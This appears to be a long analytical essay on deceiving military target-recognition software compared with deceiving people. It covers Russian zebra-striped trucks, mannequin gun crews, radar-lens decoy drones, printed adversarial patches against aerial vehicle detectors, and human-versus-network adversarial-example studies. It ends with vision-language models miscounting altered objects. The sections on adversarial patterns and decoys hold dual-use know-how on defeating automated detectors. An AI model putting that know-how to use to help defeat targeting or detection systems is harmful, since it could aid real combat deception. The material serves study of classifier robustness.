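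This explains why a classifier might fail, but not which error it would make. Shaya's radar network labelled most images of vehicles missing from its library as vehicles that were in it, so an unfamiliar truck may still be classified as a truck. The paint removes colour and surface texture but leaves the truck's overall shape and engine heat, and Burgert and colleagues found that modern networks lose little accuracy when colour or texture disappears. However, stripes also add strong false edges inside the outline, which those tests did not include.

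Perhaps more important, De Cubber said that developers of military systems keep the list of targets narrow so that a program trained on military buses does not identify school buses as targets. Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilian trucks also use. If their software accepts only close matches to known military trucks, the paint only has to stop a truck from looking like a military one.

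A person, however, can see a striped truck more easily than a green one, because the stripes stand out against fields and asphalt. An observer who sees stripes on a KAMAZ recognises both the truck and the attempt to disguise it. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like this, so an observer could treat any striped truck as hostile. This drawback is the best evidence that the Russians meant the paint to fool machines, since it makes little sense to make a truck more conspicuous to human observers.

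The paint could therefore help mainly while software is searching a road, before an operator sees the truck. Ukraine's defence-technology programme, Brave1, says an operator authorises every strike. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, doubts that the paint matters once an operator has the truck in view. An operator with a thermal camera might not notice it at all. Engineers could also retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, perhaps so that it treats the stripes as a sign of a military vehicle. The Russians could then change the pattern.

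There is slightly better evidence for an earlier Russian measure. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers parked with old tyres on their wings. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, cited this as a standard example of the problem, saying that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was in a position to know about such models, but she was speaking generally and did not describe a missile or drone that had missed.

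### Why ships wore dazzle paint

Journalists call the truck paint "dazzle" after a scheme that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for the Royal Navy in 1917, when German submarines were sinking large numbers of Allied ships. The two look alike, but Wilkinson's paint exploited a different weakness. A submarine officer could see a ship through his periscope, but to hit it he had to estimate its range, course and speed, and aim at where it would be when the torpedo arrived.

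Suppose a ship is crossing in front of a submarine at 12 knots, and a torpedo needs 90 seconds to reach the ship's path. The ship covers about 560 metres in that time. An officer who judges its speed as 10 knots will aim about 90 metres too far back, and if the ship is 120 metres long, the torpedo will pass behind it. High-contrast shapes that obscured the angle of the bow, or made perspective hard to judge, could cause such errors without hiding the ship.

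In Bell and Whaley's scheme, this is dazzling in the strict sense. The stripes on a truck are meant to stop software from reporting a truck at all, so if they work, the result is closer to masking. They would be of little use for Wilkinson's purpose, because a drone that keeps its target in view corrects its course as it flies, and an early mistake about the truck's speed hardly matters. An article from The Economist, which Infobae published in Spanish, draws the same contrast between ships and trucks. It adds that some Russian drones now carry dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

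### Dummy gun crews beside the road

In early November 2026, Ukrainian and Russian channels that monitor the war published pictures of a deception that works by supplying false cues. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniform and helmets beside mock machine guns. The trucks imitate the mobile fire groups that Russia uses to shoot down drones along its supply roads. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, a video from the Ukrainian channel Exilenova+ shows three such vehicles on a short stretch of road, one with a dummy soldier. The channel also reported small roadside shelters and dugouts with mannequins inside. UA.NEWS's *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) says that the vehicles no longer run.

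From the air, the dummies have the outline of a gun crew. A wrecked car has no warm engine, and a mannequin does not move or give off body heat, so anything that checks for heat or movement could tell the difference, unless the Russians add heaters. If a drone attacks a decoy, the attacker still loses more than the deceiver. RFE/RL reports that a Hornet costs about $6,000, while the target would be a scrap vehicle and some old clothes.

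It is much less clear whom or what the dummies are meant to deceive than it is with the trucks. The Ukrainian news site Focus notes that the people who published the pictures did not say what the dummies were for, and that analysts only suggested they were a defence against drones that find targets by themselves. UNN calls that purpose likely and says there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Several outlets carried the story within two days, but they relied on a few monitoring channels, mainly Exilenova+, so their agreement adds little evidence.

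The dummies could also be meant for people. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, citing The Telegraph, described mannequins in uniform that stood in a row in a wood in October 2024, one of them apparently holding a launcher. Keir Giles, an analyst at the British research institute Chatham House, thought they could make the human pilots of small attack drones doubt whether they had the right target. A row of false gun crews might also persuade an operator to avoid a road, or to use up drones on it. Stripes on a truck help it deceive software but make it easier for people to spot, which shows that they are aimed at software. A convincing dummy may deceive either, so its appearance doesn't show which one the Russians meant to deceive.

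Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases, a much cheaper kind of decoy that may draw a missile or drone onto empty concrete. A painting copies only the shape seen from directly above, since it has no height, shadow or heat.

### Radar lenses on unarmed drones

The most widely used and best-documented of these deceptions works on radar. Russia mixes drones without warheads among the armed Shahed drones it launches at Ukrainian cities. These decoys include the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Foam and wood reflect radar poorly, so a bare decoy would return a much weaker echo than a Shahed. The makers therefore install a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material with a reflecting surface on one side. The lens focuses an incoming radar pulse and sends it back towards the radar, so the decoy returns the echo of a larger object.

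According to Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (2024), Russia planned the scheme in late 2022, and by November 2024 unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine. The article's sources were an anonymous person familiar with Russia's drone production and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert. VietTimes' *Ukraine tung bằng chứng UAV mồi nhử của Nga* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service put the share at about half of the more than 2,000 drones launched in October 2024. The service had also examined wreckage, and its officers say the decoys can imitate a Shahed's radar signal. Together, these reports are good evidence that the decoys are numerous and that their radar echoes resemble those of armed drones.

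The Associated Press report describes blips on radar screens and defenders who have seconds to decide whether to fire, so it is not evidence about classifiers. An anonymous source said the purpose of the decoys was to create "complete uncertainty", which makes this an ambiguity-increasing deception. The lens removes a difference in radar echo between armed and unarmed drones, so neither a person nor a machine can separate them by setting a threshold on echo strength. Defenders have this problem even if they know exactly what Russia is doing.

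Decoys use up the defender's interceptors. If half of the incoming drones are decoys and defenders fire one interceptor at every drone and never miss, they use two interceptors for each armed drone they stop. That costs $1 million with missiles at $500,000 each, or about $5,000 with Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, which costs about $2,500. Cheaper interceptors therefore reduce the money lost to decoys, even if defenders can't tell decoys from armed drones.

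High-quality decoys of ground vehicles cost far more than the small drones that might attack them. In an article for War on the Rocks, a veteran of the fighting around Pokrovsk who founded a decoy company, Fog Defence, puts the price of high-quality inflatable armoured vehicles at between $10,000 and $100,000. Radio emitters and other electronics make them more convincing to machines but keep them expensive. The drones cost about $400 before their sensor and explosive. Such a decoy is therefore worth its price only if it does more than use up a drone, such as protecting a real tank or drawing attention away from troop movements. The veteran found no record of anyone using disposable emitters cheap enough to match the drones.

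### Tests of printed patterns

A more calculated way of breaking cues is to have a program work out a pattern that lowers a detector's score as far as possible. In most published tests, researchers add the pattern digitally to existing pictures. Fewer have printed one, put it on a vehicle and photographed the result, although anyone using it in a war would need a physical pattern.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report both kinds of test against a YOLOv3 detector trained for the study on overhead pictures of cars. The program that made the patterns had full access to the detector. Cameras viewed three civilian cars from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at about 60 metres. The table shows what share of the normal score the detector still gave a car on the street below the building.

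| Position of the pattern | Added to pictures by computer | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof of the car | 27% | 20% to 34% |
| On the ground around the car | 14% | 43% and 75% |

In digital tests, the strips on the ground did better than the roof pattern, although they altered only the car's surroundings. Once printed, they did worse. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb, while the roof pattern moves with the car. The roof pattern was also unreliable when viewed from a drone over a car park, where the detector's score fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light.

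These figures show how much of its detection score a car keeps, not how often the detector misses it. With a normal score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, a car that keeps 20% of its score falls to 0.18 and goes undetected, but one that keeps 75% scores 0.68 and is still detected. Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the photographs may be several years older than the paper. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and newer detectors may respond differently.

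A September 2026 test of a printed decal found no effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without the decal under three kinds of lighting. They took 24 pairs of pictures, 21 of them at distances equivalent to the heights they had simulated, between 19 and 63 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures with the decal.

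The decal may still work some of the time despite its 21 failures. If its true success rate were 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be 0.867²¹, or about 5%, so Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3% as an upper limit. The test therefore cannot rule out the 12.1% rate from their simulations. The 13.3% limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and pictures from the same position are not independent. Seven independent failures would put the limit at about 35%. The only success came at a closer distance, outside the simulated range.

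The decal also worked less well at a distance in the simulations. Against a program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, with the camera looking almost straight down, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres. A higher camera records less of the pattern's fine detail. The decal never succeeded when the camera looked from a shallow angle.

In the simulated tests, an unoptimised decal of the same size also made the detectors lose some vehicles. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. For one detector, the success rate was 5.3% with the optimised decal and 4.9% with the unoptimised one. A published success rate without such a comparison may mostly measure the effect of covering part of a vehicle.

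Some recent tests report greater success, but under conditions far from a battlefield. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto printed models 18 centimetres long in near-darkness. The detector missed every one, though the test used only a small number of pictures. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi for its real-world photographs. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which is intended for military users, explicitly does not claim that its patterns would work in the field.

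Like the stripes on the trucks, patterns calculated to defeat machines alone are easy for people to notice, so *VFACamou* (2026) tries to design clothing that deceives both. Researchers have also begun to test machines against ordinary camouflage, which is designed first to deceive the human eye. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected photographs of seven types of military vehicle, including the Leopard 2 and the T-90, under foliage, netting and covers that also work outside visible light. Most were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles remained plainly visible. A detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another when the camouflage hid parts such as the hull or turret, so pictures like these test identification more than detection.

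None of these tests quite matches the trucks in Ukraine. The strongest results come from patterns calculated against a detector that the attacker could examine, and Russian painters presumably cannot examine the software in a Hornet. Patterns can be much less effective without that access. The boat pattern caused misses of only 5% to 8% against a detector that had not been used to design it. Hand-painted stripes may be closer still to the unoptimised comparison decal. But they cover a whole truck, whereas the decals covered part of a roof, and nobody has published a test of stripes on a full-size truck seen from a drone.

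### What fielded classifiers did

No public record shows how a classifier in use on either side scored a striped truck, a dummy gun crew or a decoy. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting to Russian camouflage but would not discuss specifics. In the War on the Rocks article, the founder of Fog Defence says he saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call. He has a commercial reason to claim that decoys deceive machines, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that outsiders cannot observe what classifiers decide.

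The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The video does not establish that anyone deceived the drone, because the cause might have been a cue in the debris, a lost track or a fault in the steering.

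Counting strikes would not show whether stripes fool the software, because drone units publish their hits but rarely their misses, and a truck that the software ignored leaves no video of an attack. Suppose that 100 published strikes on trucks in a month include five on striped ones. If 5% of the trucks on the roads had stripes, the paint made no difference. If 20% did, drones hit striped trucks only about a fifth as often as plain ones, but the striped trucks might have used quieter roads. A fair comparison would need the software's scores for painted and unpainted trucks on the same road, in the same light and at the same distance. Ukrainian drone units may well have suitable recordings, but publishing them would show Russia which patterns work.

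## Whether a machine is easier or harder to deceive than a person

Some military writers expect software to make armies easier to deceive, and others expect it to make them harder to deceive. Armies don't publish how their classifiers perform against decoys, so both sides argue from expert opinion, interviews and laboratory experiments. They also mean different things by "easier". It can mean that fooling a machine takes less paint or less knowledge of the enemy, or that one trick works on every copy of the software. A person or machine that is hard to fool about what an object is may also be easy to fool about how many there are.

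### Why a machine might be easier to deceive

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two U.S. Army officers and historians, argue in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that software recognises patterns well but copes badly when something outside its training data changes what a situation means. A planner can therefore flood it with false signals or present it with something new. Misleading a human commander, they argue, demands much more, because the planner must learn what information the commander seeks and which biases shape how he reads it. But novelty only makes some error more likely. It doesn't let the deceiver choose which error, as a convincing false story does.

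One reason novelty works, according to Todd Humphreys, the engineer who commented on Russia's striped trucks, is that recognition programs often rely on very specific features of an object, so a deceiver has to obscure only those. His Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin calls this weakness "brittleness".

The best evidence that machines are easier to deceive than people comes from adversarial examples, pictures that researchers alter to make a network fail. A program starts with an ordinary photograph and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the score for a wrong label. It then changes every pixel slightly in that direction, within a fixed limit.

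Such small changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A simple classifier like the earlier ones might have 10,000 pixels as its inputs, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Brightness runs from 0 to 255. Shifting every pixel by 2 levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises z by 10,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 20, which is enough to take a score from almost 0 to almost 1. Shifting every pixel by 2 levels at random would typically move z by only about 0.2, because most of the changes cancel out. A person would hardly notice either change. Real networks are more complicated, but they can also add up thousands of differences that are each too small for anyone to care about.

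None of this evidence about deceiving machines comes from a battlefield. Askew and Salinas cite no test of software, and their two historical cases, the battle of Cannae and Fortitude South, involved deceiving people. Humphreys reasons from how classifiers work and reports no measurement of the paint's effect. The laboratory results are solid, but the researchers edited the image after the camera took it. An enemy in the field can change only the object in front of the camera, and printed patterns worked less reliably when the distance or angle changed.

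An exercise in China came closer to field conditions. According to Defense One (2025), the Blue side seemed to be destroying enemy batteries in waves until exercise control stopped the action and revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its own fire units. The Red commander explained that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had directed fire at them, and the firing had given away Blue's positions. The software did not prevent Blue's losses, but the exercise doesn't show that people working without it would have done better, and people were probably involved in Blue's decisions as well.

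### Why a machine might be harder to deceive

The opposite case appears in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. One of its key findings is that software on Ukrainian drones counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It attributes this to the software's ability to work without tiring and pick up subtle distinctions that a person might miss.

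The same study lists decoys and camouflage first among the obstacles to automatic target recognition, and says that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse both algorithms and human operators. The two statements are compatible if software does better than people but still makes many mistakes. However, CSIS offers no test of this. It relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in saying that their software recognizes deception. CSIS also describes the technology in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking, and in need of constant retraining to keep up with new decoys.

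Some of what looks like a software advantage comes from the sensor. CSIS describes an American reconnaissance drone, the Skydio X10D, whose thermal camera measures temperature and can show whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. That would expose an unheated dummy to a person viewing the thermal image as well as to a program, so a fair comparison has to give both the same sensor.

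A better argument that machines are harder to deceive, and one that needs no experiment, is that an image classifier has no input through which a story could reach it. The double agent Garbo could not have influenced a program that counted boats in photographs, whatever he wrote to his German controllers, although the canvas landing craft in the English harbours could have if German aircraft had photographed them. Such software would have been immune to false reports like Garbo's, which were the half of the Allied deception in 1944 that worked.

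### People and machines looking at the same pictures

Tests that directly compare people and software on the same camouflaged vehicles are hard to find. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, for example, tests its patterns against detectors and leaves human factors to controlled studies that have not yet been done. Psychologists and computer scientists have instead compared people and software on everyday objects, mostly using pictures designed to mislead neural networks.

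Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to make ten networks mistake cats for dogs, spiders for snakes, or broccoli for cabbages, or the reverse. They first gave the networks a layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the human eye does. The changes, of up to 32 brightness levels, were visible, but a person with time to look would still generally name the right object. Two networks not used to design the changes gave the intended wrong answer in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of picture.

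Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and pressed a button to choose one of two answers. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the computed pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. This disturbs the picture just as much, but the pattern no longer matches the object, and it changed fewer than 1.5% of the two networks' answers. People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the controls. Of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the altered pictures.

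The researchers also gave people a choice between two wrong answers. They altered a picture of, say, an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the intended animal more than half the time. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that extra time lets later stages of vision send information back to earlier ones, which the networks in the study cannot do.

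Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the extra errors from brief viewing at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the same 38 participants, divided in the same way among the three pairs, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment. Their newer experiments had no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, altered towards different labels, and said which looked more like a cat. When the alterations were only 2 brightness levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the pictures chose that version on 85.3%.

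The 2-point bias is real, since hundreds of people took part and it grew with the size of the alteration, but it appeared when people were forced to choose between two pictures. When participants only had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with alterations of 16 levels. The test closest to a sentry's task, which is to identify what is there rather than compare two pictures, gave about 50 people unlimited time to call a heavily altered animal a cat or a dog. They erred 13.5% of the time, against 8.9% with the control pattern, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the alteration may simply have covered useful parts of the animal.

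Researchers offer several reasons for the gap between people and networks. People learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for many purposes, while the networks learned only to label still pictures. Networks trained on more pictures, or on several tasks at once, are harder to fool with altered pictures, so the gap should shrink as the software improves.

### Can people see what the machine sees?

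Other experiments used pictures that look meaningless to people but that a network labels with confidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a machine had given each picture. People guessed well above chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Zhou and Firestone had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network at above-chance rates when they had 48 labels to choose from. Anyone who matched the network on 2 of 48 pictures counted towards that figure, and by the same method a blindfolded group would score about 45%. No participant in those two experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.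 The average level of agreement is more informative:

| Pictures | Labels to choose from | People agreed with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns | The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Meaningless patterns | The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Meaningless patterns | All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Computer models of objects with altered surfaces | The network's label and a random one | 60% | 50% |
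| Ten of the patterns, retested by Dujmović and colleagues | The network's label and three random ones | 50% | 25% |
| The same ten patterns | The network's label and three plausible rivals | 28.5% | 25% |

The last two rows explain most of the disagreement. One picture shows a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano with more than 99% confidence, choosing from a thousand labels. People can use the picture to rule out labels unrelated to orange curves, so they choose "volcano" when those are the only alternatives. They do little better than guess when the options include a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

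Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if a visible pattern reliably fools a capable vision system and also fools other systems, people will tend to see a likeness to whatever it imitates. If so, an officer could judge by eye whether a dummy would fool enemy software, and a dummy good enough for the machine would also have some effect on people. The retest gives little support for relying on this conjecture. People's agreement with the network varied widely among patterns it had given the same label, from well above chance for the better examples to well below chance for the worse ones. A deceiver who only wants to hide a tank also doesn't need the pattern to resemble anything.

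*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes computed with ordinary networks left people's answers stable. Equally small changes computed with networks hardened against alteration strongly disrupted what people saw and could push them towards a chosen category. People were almost as sensitive to these changes as the hardened networks were. Part of the apparent human advantage therefore came from testing people with changes computed on ordinary networks, which were poorly suited to deceiving them. A network that resists alteration still need not sort objects as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) claims.

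Newer networks have also narrowed the gap with people in handling ordinary damage to pictures, as CLIP did in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. The experiments that make machines look most fragile mostly used older networks, and all of them used computer images of things unrelated or barely related to war.

### Six differences that matter to a deceiver

Unlike classifiers, people consider whether what they see is plausible. A person who sees a tank-shaped object on a church roof looks for another explanation. A classifier might also give the object a low score if none of its training images showed a tank against a roof, but it could give a real tank on an unfamiliar road a low score too. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A network with a fixed list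 of labels can only pick the best match. But people judge plausibility by their expectations, which can mislead them. In 1973, the Israelis expected an exercise, so the bridging equipment at the Suez Canal looked to them like part of one.

A coherent story can influence a person but doesn't affect an image classifier, even when the story is true. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of both real and inflatable tanks, and a reliable agent reports that eight of the ten vehicles in a wood are inflatable. An analyst can then put the chance that any flagged vehicle is real at 20%, but the classifier's scores don't change.

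Suspicion is harder to compare because it requires thinking about whoever arranged the scene. An article in War on the Rocks points out that people learn as toddlers to explain an unclear action by imagining a mind like their own behind it, and argues that AI perceives the world differently, especially human intentions. Somebody who sees ten guns in the open, without crews or tracks, may ask why the enemy is making them so easy to find. A classifier can report the guns but cannot treat their visibility as evidence about the enemy. Engineers could add a "dummy" label, but this would teach the software what dummies look like, not why somebody might place one there. Still, people often use suspicion badly, as when the recipients in Whaley's sample rejected genuine enemy plans, whereas a classifier never rejects a real tank because it looks too much like bait.

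A classifier is clearly harder to deceive than a person over a long shift, because it doesn't tire and gives the same picture the same score after ten hours as after ten minutes. A deceiver can choose the hour when a human watcher is tired, or wear watchers down with harmless alarms, as the Germans apparently did to British radar operators in 1942. The hour affects a classifier only through changes in light and weather. Elsayed's results suggest that people are also easier to deceive when rushed, since alterations that hardly mislead a person with time to look can mislead one who gets only a glimpse. An operator who has two seconds for each picture is therefore a poorer check on software than laboratory tests without a time limit would suggest.

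Classifiers respond to details that people ignore, which can make them easier or harder to deceive. Compression traces, the grass around a vehicle or a shift of two brightness levels can all change a label. A deceiver can exploit this only by controlling the detail, and most such details are lost through distance, dust and camera movement. The same sensitivity could help a defender, because a network might learn a small difference in reflection or edges that no person would notice if its training pictures include enough dummies. This is probably the best version of the claim in the CSIS study, but it would hold only for kinds of dummy that the engineers had already collected, and it might fail when the enemy changed supplier.

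People and classifiers also learn differently from being deceived. An analyst who finds that one tank was rubber can look for seams and missing tracks the same afternoon, without needing a thousand examples. Zhou and Firestone saw signs of quick learning in one experiment, in which people matched labels to eight pictures of coloured static and improved over the course of the task. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so some of the gain may have come from eliminating pictures already used. People can also draw the wrong lesson and start to suspect that real tanks are rubber, and an analyst who changes jobs takes the lesson with them.

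A classifier with fixed weights does not improve until engineers retrain it. CSIS gives a rare figure for how long this takes. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week of recordings, after which its makers update every station remotely. No army could retrain all its analysts in a week. But the enemy can respond with new paint, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* describes this cycle. Retraining also depends on someone discovering the mistake. If the software misses a truck and nobody finds out, no picture of that truck enters the next training set.

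### Ten identical dummies

People and machines can make mistakes in different patterns even if they make them equally often. Suppose a deceiver sets out ten identical dummy tanks, each with a 30% chance of fooling an analyst or a classifier. If ten analysts each examine one dummy and judge independently, the chance that the dummies fool all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If one classifier instead examines all ten, and the images are alike in everything that affects its score, it gives them all the same label. There is then a 30% chance that all ten dummies fool it and a 70% chance that none do.

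The expected number of successes is three in both cases, so the analysts and the classifier would score the same on a test that measured only average error rates. But they are very different for the deceiver, because the enemy might take three tanks in a wood for a patrol and might move a brigade in response to ten.

Analysts who share a preconception are not independent either. Suppose that half the time they all expect tanks in that wood, and each dummy has a 50% chance of success. The rest of the time they expect none, and the chance is 10%. The average is still 30%. With a stronger preconception, the analysts might be so sure of finding tanks that each dummy has a 90% chance a third of the time and no chance otherwise, which also averages 30%.

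| Who judges the ten dummies | No successes | At least eight successes | Ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent analysts | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| Ten analysts with a moderate shared expectation | 17% | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| Ten analysts with a strong shared expectation | 67% | 31% | 12% |
| One classifier, identical images | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The moderate expectation makes complete success about 80 times more likely than with independent analysts. With the strong expectation, the dummies succeed at least eight times about as often as they do against the classifier. An army that replaces ten like-minded analysts with one program may therefore lose less protection than the first calculation suggests.

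The classifier's errors are also less uniform in practice, because its scores vary with each dummy's angle, lighting and background. It is most likely to make the same error on all the dummies when the score depends mainly on a feature they all share, such as a gun barrel of the right length or the type of rubber.

The 30% also means something different in the two cases. For an independent analyst, it reflects variation between people and from one moment to the next. A classifier gives an identical image the same score every time, so the 30% reflects the deceiver's ignorance about whether this design works. A deceiver who could run a copy of the enemy's software would test many designs and build only the ones that succeed. The deceiver would learn much less about other analysts by testing designs on a few captured ones.

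Ukrainian developers seem to understand the danger of an enemy obtaining their software. CSIS reports that they encrypt the software on their drones to make copying difficult, and that one widely used targeting module, VGI-9, needs a PIN code before each mission. But some developers also build on open-source vision software and train on public data, which an enemy could use to make a similar program. In Elsayed's experiment, two networks gave the wrong answer in 57% to 89% of cases, although they had played no part in designing the altered pictures. Because the experiment altered image files, it is weak evidence of whether a physical dummy that fools one program would fool another. But it suggests that a second program can't be relied on to catch the first one's mistakes, since programs trained on similar pictures may have much the same weaknesses.

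Varied evidence helps the defender, which is the other side of Jones's dilemma. If a radar, a thermal camera and a person on the ground examine every dummy, and each dummy has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of them, only 2.7% will fool all three. But a single design, such as a heater under a metal-coated shell, may fool both the radar and the thermal camera, and then the errors are no longer independent.

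### What it is, how many there are and what they are for

An attentive person with time to look is harder to fool about the identity of a single object than most classifiers are, at least with small alterations or strange paint. Experiments with everyday pictures support this fairly well, although hardened and newer networks come closer to people, and nobody has published an equivalent test with military vehicles. The person's advantage shrinks when they are tired or hurried. A faithful full-size dummy may fool both if they have only a picture to go on, and a better sensor probably matters more than whether a person or a program interprets its output. A deceiver who knows nothing about the software can only guess which cue to change, so the classifier's weakness is often less useful than it appears.

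When a machine estimates the size of a force, its chief weakness is that it repeats its errors. A deceiver who finds one dummy that works can deploy many copies, as the Red commander in the Chinese exercise seems to have done with his decoy guns. But people have overcounted just as badly when their sources had a common origin. German estimates of the army in south-east England in 1944 depended heavily on agents who all worked for the British. A defender can reduce the danger in both cases by counting with different kinds of sources. With software, engineers who find one dummy can also search for every other object that looks the same.

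An ordinary image classifier cannot be wrong about an enemy's intention, because none of its labels refers to one. Commanders who use it can still be deceived, because they have to judge what the labelled objects are for. At Cannae in 216 BC, the Romans could see nearly the whole of Hannibal's army. He had put his weaker troops, Gauls and Spaniards, in the centre, where an impatient enemy would see the chance of a quick victory. The Romans drove their main force into the centre, packed so closely that they could hardly fight, while his African infantry and cavalry closed in around them. Software that identified and counted every Carthaginian unit correctly would have shown that the centre was weak, but not that the weakness was part of a trap.

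## Machines that also hold expectations: language models and data fusion

An ordinary image classifier gives a picture the same score whatever an agent reports or a commander believes, but armies now also use programs whose output can depend on such information. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and summarise reports. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. A fusion system combines reports from many sensors into tracks, which are running estimates of where each object is and where it is going. These programs do not have beliefs about the enemy as an analyst does, but each favours some answers before the evidence arrives. In this limited sense they have expectations, which a deceiver may be able to exploit.

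### When the usual answer replaces the picture

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made small changes to pictures of familiar things, such as giving dogs a fifth leg, putting a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo and adding a row to a chessboard. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Five leading models of early 2025, made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the ordinary object. The models counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time.

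The models counted less accurately the easier the object was to recognise. Writing the object's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while removing the background raised it from 17% to 38%. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a simple rule, except in one cell. More than half of the models' wrong answers about that cell gave the number that the rule predicted. The models could not have memorised these grids, so a picture can create an expectation as well as trigger a memorised one.

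Two tests used newer models and a similar design. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked 16 models to count parts such as ears and wheels in 554 pairs of pictures. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, also covered other features, including clothing and brain scans.

| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
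| Vo and colleagues | Five models of early 2025, average | 100% | 17.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sixteen models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows do not measure progress over time. GPT-5 scored 47% on Sun's pictures but only 31% on Vo's. Sun and colleagues also stated the usual case in the question, which may have pushed the models towards it. Alzahrani and colleagues offered four answers, so guessing would give 25%. Their human score uses the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so one hurried person would do worse than the table suggests. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but switching it on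 in four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

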